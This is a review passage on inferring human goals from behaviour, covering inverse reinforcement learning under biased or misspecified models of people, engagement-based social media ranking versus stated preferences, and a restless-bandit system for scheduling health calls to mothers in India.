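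These solutions all assume that the person's way of planning is known. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's biases. The learner observes only the behaviour, π = p(R).

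For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A trivial example is a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is. So no behaviour rules out any reward function, even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help either. Whatever an AI system then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst-case loss under some reward function that remains possible.

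Preferring simple explanations does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they show that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that they get a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do, and pursue it perfectly. A third is that they get a reward of −1 for doing it, and always choose the worst action available. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three add only a few lines of code to that.

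Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If planner p with reward R explains the behaviour, then so does a backwards version of p with reward −R, and this explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer. In the worked example, a person who likes the far reward but is impatient looks the same as one who dislikes it and is bad at avoiding things they dislike.

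Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones, so a learner that favours short programs would actively avoid it. Their reasons are plausible. A full account would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds after hearing an argument. The results depend on the programming language too, because someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest. The argument about opposite goals doesn't rely on the conjecture and requires only a language in which a minus sign adds little to a program's length.

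*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares such explanations to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so no experiment will change their relative probability. Either explanation can be used to forecast the person's behaviour, but a system that acts for the person would bring the far reward under one and keep it away under the other.

### Assumptions that break the tie

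People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them will be enough for a learner to infer the rest from data.

Some assumptions would be hardly controversial, such as that people don't systematically choose what is worst for them. This rules out the explanations with opposite goals, but the person could still be impatient and value the far reward at 10, or patient and value it at less than 5. To decide between these, the learner needs an assumption about structure. Suppose it assumes that the person always takes the best option and discounts every reward at the same unknown rate. The person chose the far reward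 over a near reward of 8 when both were equally distant, so its value R is more than 8. They chose the near reward of 4 when the far one was two steps further away, so γ²R is less than 4. The discount factor γ must then be below 0.71, which rules out the patient person's 0.9. With this assumption and these choices, the learner can infer that the person is impatient without being told their discount rate. The calculation fails if the person in fact discounts large rewards less steeply than small ones.

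Researchers can also assume the goal and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. This works because hardly anyone would dispute the goal.

The impossibility argument shows that designers must add assumptions from outside the data, but not how accurate those assumptions have to be. No designer will get them exactly right.

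### Mistakes that leave the goal intact

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the behavioural model do no harm. Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the way the person really behaves, where each turns a reward function into behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward function whose predicted behaviour under f matches the person's actual behaviour under g. The model f is robust to this mistake if the reward function it finds is always equivalent to the true one. In symbols,

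if f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would find an equivalent reward if f were correct, and that the person never behaves in a way that f rules out.

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, two reward functions are equivalent if the same policies are optimal for both. Under the stronger one, they must rank all policies in the same order.

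| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if the optimal policies must be right | Errors it tolerates if the whole order must be right |
|---|---|---|
| People always choose optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as people take the best action most often and every other action sometimes | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy (the model behind maximum-entropy IRL) | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

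A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the right optimal policies even if people's slips don't follow the exponential formula, provided that the best action in each state is the one people take most often. A systematic bias can violate this condition, as it does for a commuter who habitually takes the longer route and for the impatient person in the worked example.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics under either standard. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount rate surprising, since researchers tend to choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. The result holds because a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by bonuses that cancel at 0.9. At a true rate of 0.5 those bonuses don't cancel, so the reward functions can have different optimal policies, and the learner may infer the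 wrong function. The proof assumes so little about the behavioural model that it probably covers most future models. There are exceptions when the designers know a lot about the goal. For example, if a person wants only one thing, the discount rate doesn't affect the best way to get it.

### How fast the error grows

This standard is strict because a reward function is either equivalent to the true one or not. Hong and colleagues instead asked how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and proved two theorems that seem to conflict.

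A tiny error in the behavioural model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. When actions vary continuously, for any set of recorded actions there is a possible person whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, and whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred from those actions is more than half the largest possible.

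Their example shows how contrived such a person has to be. Suppose the unknown reward is a number θ between 0 and 1, a higher θ makes higher actions more rewarding, and the record contains a single action close to 1. A Boltzmann learner infers that θ is close to 1. But if this person's θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann rule predicts to choose an action in a small range around the recorded one. The range can be so narrow that this quirk hardly affects the person's overall behaviour, but the quirk makes the recorded action overwhelming evidence that θ is close to 0.

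The good news is a theorem that excludes people like this. It assumes that both the true and the assumed probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward. Roughly, as the value of an option rises, an action that has become less attractive can't become more attractive again. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate even better won't lead them to choose vanilla. Then

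average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

where c measures how strong the log-concavity is, and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A better behavioural model therefore guarantees a smaller limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount rate, or to the error in the dynamics.

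These limits are very loose. For two actions, rewards of up to 10, a true rate of 0.5 and an assumed rate of 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of 320. In the noisy version of the worked example, the actual divergence is about 1.9. The theorem offers reassurance that improving the model of behaviour leads towards more accurate inferences about goals, but a designer could not use it to certify a particular model.

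The experiments give a better idea of how large the error is. In small grid worlds, a simulated person could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or take a longer, more dangerous path to a goal of unknown value. Some of these simulated people underestimated the risk of slipping off course, and others were short-sighted. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the learner had to infer where the landing pad was by observing pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, the error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

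Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and mixed it into a learner's model that had assumed near-perfect piloting. As the program's share grew, the learner's estimate of the landing pad's location steadily improved. This test was favourable to the theory, because the researchers already had the correct model and added more of it at each step. Designers who add a bias to their model can't be sure that the change makes it more accurate. The learner also had to infer only a single number, and the theory assumes that exactly one reward fits best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

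Skalse and Abate say that no standard model tolerates a wrong discount rate, and Hong and colleagues limit the damage that a wrong rate can do. Both results can hold because they measure different things. Suppose the person in the noisy example discounts by 0.89 and the learner assumes 0.9. The learner then puts the far reward at 9.73 instead of 10. Hong and colleagues would count this as a small error, which shrinks as the assumed rate approaches the true one. Skalse and Abate would count it as a failure, because if the person could choose between this reward and one worth 9.8 at the same distance, the learner would get their preference wrong. However small the error, it can reverse the order of two options that are close enough in value. Skalse and Abate say that a nearly correct discount rate will presumably lead to nearly correct conclusions, but that they did not analyse this case.

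How much a small error matters also depends on how the system uses the reward. Hong and colleagues note that in some environments, small errors in the inferred reward lead to large differences in outcome, so limiting the error does not guarantee that the harm will be limited.

### Biases that carry information

A bias can make a person's goals easier to infer if the learner accounts for it. Suppose the far reward in the worked example is worth either 6 or 10, and the learner has to infer which. A patient person with a discount rate of 0.9 takes the far reward in both cases, so their choice gives no information about its value. Someone with a rate of 0.7 takes it if it is worth 10 and takes the near reward if it is worth 6, so a learner that accounts for this impatience can infer the value from a single choice. If that person takes the near reward, a learner that assumes a rate of 0.9 will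 infer that the far one is worth less than 4.94, which is below both possible values.

*Human irrationality* found the same pattern in a wide range of simulations. The researchers took the equation that defines optimal planning and changed one part at a time to simulate people who were short-sighted, too optimistic, too sensitive to losses or overconfident about controlling chance events. In 20 randomly generated environments, the learner had to identify which of 64 reward functions a person had. When it was given 30 steps of behaviour and the correct model of the bias, it did better than with a perfectly rational person for at least one strength of every bias except the one based on prospect theory. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder, so the result doesn't show that irrational people are generally easier to understand.

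The same effect appeared in a simulated driving task. A driver who planned well behaved the same way whether or not they liked speed. But a short-sighted driver began to overtake on the right if they liked speed and stayed in lane if they didn't.

Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more harm than the biases themselves. The harm was sometimes so great that the learner would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess. This can happen because the learner grows more confident in the wrong answer each time it sees the same mistake. A learner that assumed the right type of bias, but had only a rough idea of its strength, still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So it is worth telling the learner that people are impatient even if designers haven't measured exactly how impatient they are.

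### Learning biases along with goals

Knowing the type of bias is valuable, and in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to infer it from demonstrations on many similar tasks. They represented the planner as a flexible model with many parameters and needed one of two extra assumptions. Either the person is close to Boltzmann-rational, so the planner can start there and adapt, or the true rewards are known for some tasks, so the learner can infer the planner from those. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult, as the impossibility argument would suggest.

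Later work has mostly assumed a particular kind of bias and estimated its details. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, study drivers who can't pay attention to everything. In their model, a driver first chooses which objects to think about, weighing the benefit of a better plan against the effort of considering each object. The driver may also tend to notice or ignore certain things, such as ice. The driver then plans as if the other objects weren't there. The learner knows the driver's goals and looks for the tendencies that make the observed route most likely. If it assumed full attention, it would have to attribute a drive across ice to what the driver wants.

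The researchers tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers. The learner could recover a tendency to ignore traffic cones much better than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even drivers who are inclined to ignore parked cars usually pay attention to them, so the tendency shows up less often in their behaviour. The biases with the worst consequences may therefore be the hardest to detect. The researchers also applied the method to recordings of real traffic, but the drivers whose attention they inferred were still artificial.

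In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inferred both a reward function and a planning depth that could change from moment to moment, using recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method correctly predicted 65 per cent of the pedestrians' actions and 72 per cent of the drivers', compared with 55 and 63 per cent for a standard method that assumes people plan all the way to the end. The inferred depths also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that they reflect something real about the person. But the inferred reward was consistent with the one the standard method found, so the better predictions are good evidence for limited foresight but weaker evidence that the method gets people's goals right.

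Forgetfulness can also look like irrationality. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people who act sensibly on an imperfect memory, and infers from their actions how their memory fails. It assumes that both the person and the learner know the true dynamics, an assumption that Skalse and Abate found to be fragile. People's beliefs about how the world works are also hard to infer from their actions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies what can still be predicted about an agent in new conditions when several sets of beliefs fit its past behaviour. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier attempts to model people's errors assumed that a person's way of acting stays fixed, which rules out anyone who is still learning the task.

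Designers can also assume no choice rule and specify only how badly they think people might choose. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best available. The learner keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Each additional person can only narrow this set, and with enough variety among them the learner can recover the right rewards even if none of them acts optimally. The researchers also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on Bradley-Terry rankings stay wrong by a fixed amount, while their own method converges on the right rewards. One reason is that methods that maximise the probability of the data tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

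The guarantee holds only if the allowances are large enough. In the worked example, a learner that assumes a discount rate of 0.9 and allows the impatient person a shortfall of 1 concludes that the far reward is worth at most 6.31, which excludes the true value of 10. An allowance of 4 raises the limit to 10.43, so the set includes the true value, but also every smaller value. The designers can't work out from the person's choices which allowance is right.

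## Treating clicks and viewing time as evidence of what people want

Social media feeds learn from far more behaviour than any of these experiments, but they use a cruder model of it. Most large platforms, including X, rank posts mainly by predicting how each user will react, rather than trying to infer a reward function. Platforms call these reactions engagement, which covers clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent watching.

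### How a click becomes a ranking

Each time the video app shows someone a video, it logs the data it had about the person and the video, and what the person then did. Each log entry becomes a training example, with the person's action as the target, coded as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, or as the number of seconds watched. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists inputs such as how many seconds a user has spent on posts about each topic and how many such posts they have liked in the last 30 days. The targets include whether the user will like a post and whether they will join a group.

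The trained model's predictions then go into a formula that ranks the posts. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop that included staff from seven platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking formula as a weighted sum, for example

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × (expected seconds watched)

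Real formulas often contain hundreds of further terms. The feed shows the posts with the highest scores first.

Designers rely on revealed preference, the assumption that choices show what people want, when they give a predicted click a positive weight, because they are then treating a likely click as a reason to show the video. The predictions themselves don't require this assumption. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the practice as predicting clicks while hoping to identify preferences.

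Designers test their weights in experiments that typically last a week or two. They also compare users over six to twelve months to see whether a change improves retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to count viewing time as well. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Choosing weights by their effect on retention still assumes that behaviour shows what people want, but it relies on their decision to return rather than on a single click.

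### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Suppose that on 60 evenings in 100 the app's user chooses on impulse and always picks the clip. On the other 40 evenings the user stops to think. If the user picks the clip on 73 evenings in total, then 13 of those 73 are evenings when the user stopped to think. On the remaining 27 of the 40, the user picks the documentary, which is about two times in three.

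The Boltzmann rule with β = 1 puts the clip about one point ahead when applied to the whole record, but puts the documentary about 0.7 points ahead when applied to the reflective evenings alone. The app has therefore wrongly inferred a preference for the clip. If impulse always favours the clip, the app makes this error whenever impulsive choices make up more than 46 per cent of the total. The count of 73 is compatible with any share from zero to 73 per cent.

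The claim that the reflective evenings show what the user really wants is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour can establish an assumption of that kind. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, make the assumption openly and work out its consequences. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping someone will take the bowl away.

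Their model describes a person scrolling through a feed, with four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self, as long as it still wants to watch.
- q, the span, is the probability after each video that the reflective self wants another.
- p, the moreishness, is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the reflective self can intervene.
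- W is what the person could have gained by spending the time of one video on something else.

The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows what a visit is worth on average. It wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. After that, the person stays only while the impulsive self is hooked, which adds an average of p/(1 − p) videos. Each of these costs W and brings nothing. So

utility of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

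length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the person stays away and the length is zero.

If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, with no moreishness (p = 0), the person watches five videos on average and gains 10. A platform could double the length of the visit by finding videos with a longer span, q = 0.9, which would raise the person's gain to 20. It could also do so by raising p to five sixths, which would cut the gain to 5. The average visit is ten videos long in both cases, so a designer who looks only at that average can't tell which change has happened.

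If the platform keeps raising p, visits lengthen to 15 videos and become worth nothing to the person. If p rises any further, the person stops using the app. The designers would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because a gripping video may also be a better one. If v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p, the utility of a visit rises from 10 to about 11.5 as p increases to 0.55, then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.94. Up to p = 0.55, engagement is a good guide to what helps the user.

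Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best content available, the engaging content must be more moreish, or have a longer span and a lower value per video, or both. The second case can arise even for someone with no impulsive self, such as a person who has to sit through a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough.

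They also prove that maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For instance, if p is never above 0.05, every v is within 0.1 of 3, and the best content leads to visits of about five videos, the user loses at most about 1.2 out of a possible total of about 10. Whether real feeds come close to these conditions is an empirical question.

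The number of options on the screen also affects engagement. In a version of the model where the person picks from several thumbnails, each thumbnail has its own chance of attracting the impulsive self. If that chance is 20 per cent, at least one of ten thumbnails will succeed 89 per cent of the time. The number of options that maximises engagement therefore tends to be larger than the number that is best for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct an exception.

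### What a platform could observe

A platform can't observe p, q or v directly, but it can collect data that help estimate them. It could ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. It could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the example with p at five sixths, they would say five videos but would have watched ten. That gap is useful for diagnosis, but minimising it would be a poor goal because it is also zero for someone who never opens the app.

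Viewing time is better evidence of what people want when designers also count visitors. If a change makes visits longer but fewer people open the app, the extra minutes are suspect. Designers can also interrupt the feed with a suggested break, which gives people a chance to reflect and leave. If many leave at that moment, the earlier videos were probably holding them on impulse. Autoplay removes a natural break, so if switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip probably does more to keep people watching on impulse.

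The designers of the video app could ask the user each morning to choose that evening's video. If 60 per cent of the evening choices are impulsive, the user should choose the clip only about a third of the time in the morning. If the user simply likes clips, the figure should stay near 73 per cent. A result near a third would leave some doubt about whether the evening choices are impulsive, because people may base their morning choices on the kind of person they would like to be.

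All these tests rely on a designer to judge which self a feature engages. The model also assumes that people correctly judge what a visit is worth and that their tastes stay fixed. But someone who opens the app out of habit may keep returning long after the visits stop being worthwhile.

### Biases that pass from people to algorithms

In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly that an algorithm trained on behaviour learns people's biases along with their preferences. When people choose quickly, they fall back on habits, stereotypes and defaults. An algorithm trained on savers whose contributions come automatically out of future pay rises would infer that people like to save, while one trained on savers who have to give up present income would infer that they don't.

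People also act on what they want now instead of what they think they should do. Morewedge and colleagues mention Netflix users who fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the service recommends. Finally, people choose from what they can find, and recommenders have the most data on items that are already popular. The researchers say that without a lot of engineering, a recommender would offer Harry Potter to someone reading a French cookery book.

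Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested the claim about fast choices. They asked 981 people to choose four films from recommendations by strangers, whom they had randomly given names that suggested a race and gender. Some people had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slow clock. Rushed people were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone of their own group, compared with 1.4 points for people with plenty of time. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the others, compared with about one position higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

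A second experiment, with 753 white men, supports the theory less well. The men's preference for their own group was small and not statistically significant in either condition. It was slightly smaller among those in a rush, so their choices don't show that hurry made people more biased. The algorithms still showed a bias of 3.3 positions after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. Ranking can magnify a small difference in choices, because an algorithm averages over many similar cases and then puts the results in order.

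Agan and colleagues also examined Facebook, where 662 users in the United States rated posts from people that appeared among the first 60 items in their News Feed. The ratings ran from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Posts by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 positions higher than posts by other friends that the user wanted to see just as much. Among 200 users in India, the corresponding gap between Hindus and Muslims was 1.11 positions. The researchers found no such gap in People You May Know, the feature that suggests new friends, where users said they chose more carefully.

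The comparison fits the theory, but the two Facebook algorithms differ in many other ways, and the surveys differed too. For suggested friends, the researchers asked how familiar the person was rather than whether the user wanted the suggestion. The film experiment isolates the effect of haste much better.

### Asking users about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with stated preference, or what people say they want, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each of 806 users, they collected the top ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

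Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks the tweets they see. Yet users liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). They liked the political tweets it chose less than those in the other set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24).

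The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed contained much less of it, and users did not see more of their own side. The test can't show what a platform could do with its full supply of tweets, because each feed drew on only about twenty, half of them already selected for engagement.

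The result complicates the idea that slower choices are less biased. Agan and colleagues found that people's stated preferences favoured their own race or religion less than Facebook's feed did, but in politics, people seem to prefer their own side even after reflection.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of engagement are responsible for the mismatch between users' values and what X shows them. They surveyed 715 American X users about their values in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts did not (−0.15).

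People's likes and reposts correlated with their stated values, but their replies correlated much less, and slightly negatively for Democrats. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who replies to argue with posts may therefore be shown more posts they disagree with. This explanation rests on only 961 actions by 149 people, and the researchers have not tested it with an experiment. A mismatch in values also doesn't prove that a post was unwelcome, since someone who cares about nature may want to read about people who don't.

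Other studies let people shape the feed themselves. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that news feeds young adults arranged for themselves were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than random orderings were. The results also depend on how people are asked, however. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56 per cent of posts in feeds built from an interview about what they wanted, compared with 50 per cent in the baseline feed. They disapproved of 22 per cent, compared with 28 per cent in the baseline. Feeds that people specified through a structured form did not reliably beat the baseline.

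### Platforms that added surveys

Platforms have begun to use survey answers, so far as a supplement to engagement data. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks randomly chosen users how well the video they just saw matches their interests. Because few people answer, Meta trains a small model to predict everyone else's answers. The model's inputs include the main system's engagement predictions. Videos predicted to match a user's interests well get a modest boost in the ranking, and those predicted to match poorly move down.

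When Meta's earlier rules of thumb classed a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the survey model. In a test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. At least on this platform, designers did not have to choose between better survey ratings and higher engagement.

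In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked users in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen, and got 63,708 answers. Adding the answer as an input to a model that predicted whether someone would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched their interests, brought no significant improvement.

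The team then used predicted answers to adjust the ranking in a 14-day experiment. Users marked posts "not interested" 2.6 per cent less often and reported 1.36 per cent less content. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03 per cent. The fall in complaints is better evidence than the rise in sessions that users were happier, because users answering the survey forecast their behaviour without saying whether they approve of it. A smoker who wants to quit can correctly answer "very likely" when asked about smoking tomorrow. Bakhshi and colleagues also judged the surveys by how well they predicted return visits, so a question that measured regret about habitual use would have scored badly.

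### The case for behavioural data

Surveys also have serious weaknesses. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that it is hard to get people to give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. Small changes in wording affect the results, and people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make people angry. One platform reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers. Facebook's measures of overall satisfaction were often too noisy to guide everyday decisions. Usually, at most a few per cent of people use the controls that let them adjust a feed directly.

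People also present themselves favourably, and may not know what they like. Morewedge and colleagues criticise revealed preference, but they also reject replacing behaviour with stated preferences. People can often say which dish they prefer without knowing how they came to prefer it. A Netflix watch list full of serious films could show the user's considered judgement, or a flattering idea of their own taste. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) therefore overstates what questionnaire answers show when it treats them as users' "true satisfaction".

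Behavioural data are plentiful, and ranking posts by them keeps people on a platform longer. In 2020 Facebook and Instagram gave some users feeds mostly in chronological order. Over the next three months those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram. They also saw a larger share of posts from untrustworthy sources, although this may be because the normal feeds included quality filters as well as engagement predictions. The fall in viewing time doesn't show whether the normal feeds were better, because people would also spend longer on a feed that was just harder to stop scrolling.

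Behaviour over a longer period is stronger evidence of what people want. Facebook removed some of the quality measures, including those against clickbait, from one group's ranking formula. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases the designers would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the first weeks alone. The model of the two selves may explain this, since in it the reflective self decides whether to come back. But in that model a person returns whether a visit is worth 1 or 10, so measuring retention identifies only the worst feeds.

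In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) argue that respecting revealed preference leaves people's mistakes uncorrected, while nudging everyone towards the same choice ignores real differences in what they want. They propose algorithms that help each person think a choice through. This approach might suit a decision about a pension better than the choice of a ten-minute video.

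For feeds, Agan and colleagues suggest a less demanding way to combine clicks with stated preferences. A platform asks a small sample of users what they want, finds the kinds of content for which their clicks and answers differ, and adjusts how it ranks that content. The app could keep using clicks to choose between two documentaries but give them less weight when choosing between a documentary and a clip. This correction depends on users answering accurately. If they exaggerate how much they like documentaries, the app will recommend documentaries that they neither watch nor want.

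## Assuming that people stay the same and do not react

Clicks, return visits and survey answers describe the past. To use them for tomorrow's feed, the designers of the video app have to assume that users will choose tomorrow as they did in the records. This assumption can fail even if the records are accurate. The next choice may depend on more of the user's history than the model includes. The user's tastes may change, perhaps because of what the app has been showing. The user may also work out how the app behaves and adjust to it, for example by skipping a funny video to avoid getting twenty more. Many models rule out all three possibilities because allowing for them makes a model harder to fit and requires data that designers seldom have.

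### Two states and four probabilities

A model has the Markov property if what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken, not on how that state came about. An Indian health programme relied on this assumption to decide whom to telephone. The non-profit ARMMAN sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages with health advice. About 22 per cent drop out within three months, according to *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). Health workers can ring mothers to encourage them, but there are far too few to ring everyone. From April 2022 a system called SAHELI drew up each week's list of calls, and more than 350,000 mothers had benefited by the time the project ended in 2025.

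SAHELI counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Its model of her behaviour consists of four probabilities, which give her chance of being engaged next week. With invented numbers, they might be:

| | No call | Call |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged this week | 80% | 90% |
| Not engaged this week | 10% | 40% |

Suppose nobody gets a call. In the long run, the share of mothers who are engaged, x, stays the same from week to week, so

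x = 0.8x + 0.1(1 − x)

and x is one third. Out of 900 mothers, 300 are engaged. Each week 60 of them stop listening, and 60 of the other 600 start again. If all 900 are engaged at the beginning, the share falls to 80 per cent after one week, 66 per cent after two and 56 per cent after three.

Computer scientists call the planning problem a restless multi-armed bandit. Each mother is an "arm" that the planner can pull by calling her, and the arms are restless because mothers start and stop listening whether or not anyone calls. Finding the best plan for thousands of mothers at once is too hard, so SAHELI scores each mother separately with the Whittle index, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. The index uses a hypothetical subsidy, measured in weeks of listening, that the planner receives for each week in which a mother gets no call. Her index is the smallest subsidy at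 which calling her is no better than leaving her alone. The health workers then call the mothers with the highest indices.

In the example, a mother who is engaged this week is 70 percentage points more likely to be engaged next week than one who is not, and 49 points more likely the week after. On average, she listens for 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … = 3.33 more weeks in total. A call to a mother who has stopped listening makes her 30 points more likely to return, so it adds an average of 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 week of listening. Her index is therefore 1 if the planner values later weeks as much as earlier ones. The index of an engaged mother is only 0.2, because a call helps her less and the planner can still call her later if she stops.

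Another mother might also gain 30 points from a call, but go from 60 per cent to 90. Her index is 0.375, because she would probably be back soon without a call. A planner who looked only at the immediate effect of a call would treat these two mothers alike.

The probabilities have to come from data, and hardly any mother has received enough calls to show how she responds. Mate, Madaan and colleagues therefore sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 groups with similar listening patterns and pooled the data within each group (*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, 2021). They then assigned each new mother to a group using the details she gave at registration, such as age, education and income.

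### Better calls from worse predictions

In spring 2021, Mate and colleagues tested an early version of the system on 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. One group received no extra calls. In another, health workers called about 225 mothers a week in order of enrolment, and in a third they called the same number of mothers with the highest indices. For each week, the researchers counted how many fewer mothers were engaged than at the start, and added up these weekly drops. The total was 1,944 in the group without extra calls. Calling by index prevented 622 of these drops, or 32 per cent (p = 0.044), while calling in order of enrolment prevented only 101, which could easily be chance. Calling by index led to 28 per cent fewer drops than calling in order of enrolment, but the evidence for this difference was weaker (p = 0.098).

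The choice of mothers helps to explain the difference. In the first week, all the calls based on the index went to disengaged mothers, compared with 64 per cent of the calls made in order of enrolment. Of the disengaged mothers called that week, 31 per cent in the index group were listening again by week seven, compared with 14 per cent in the enrolment-order group.

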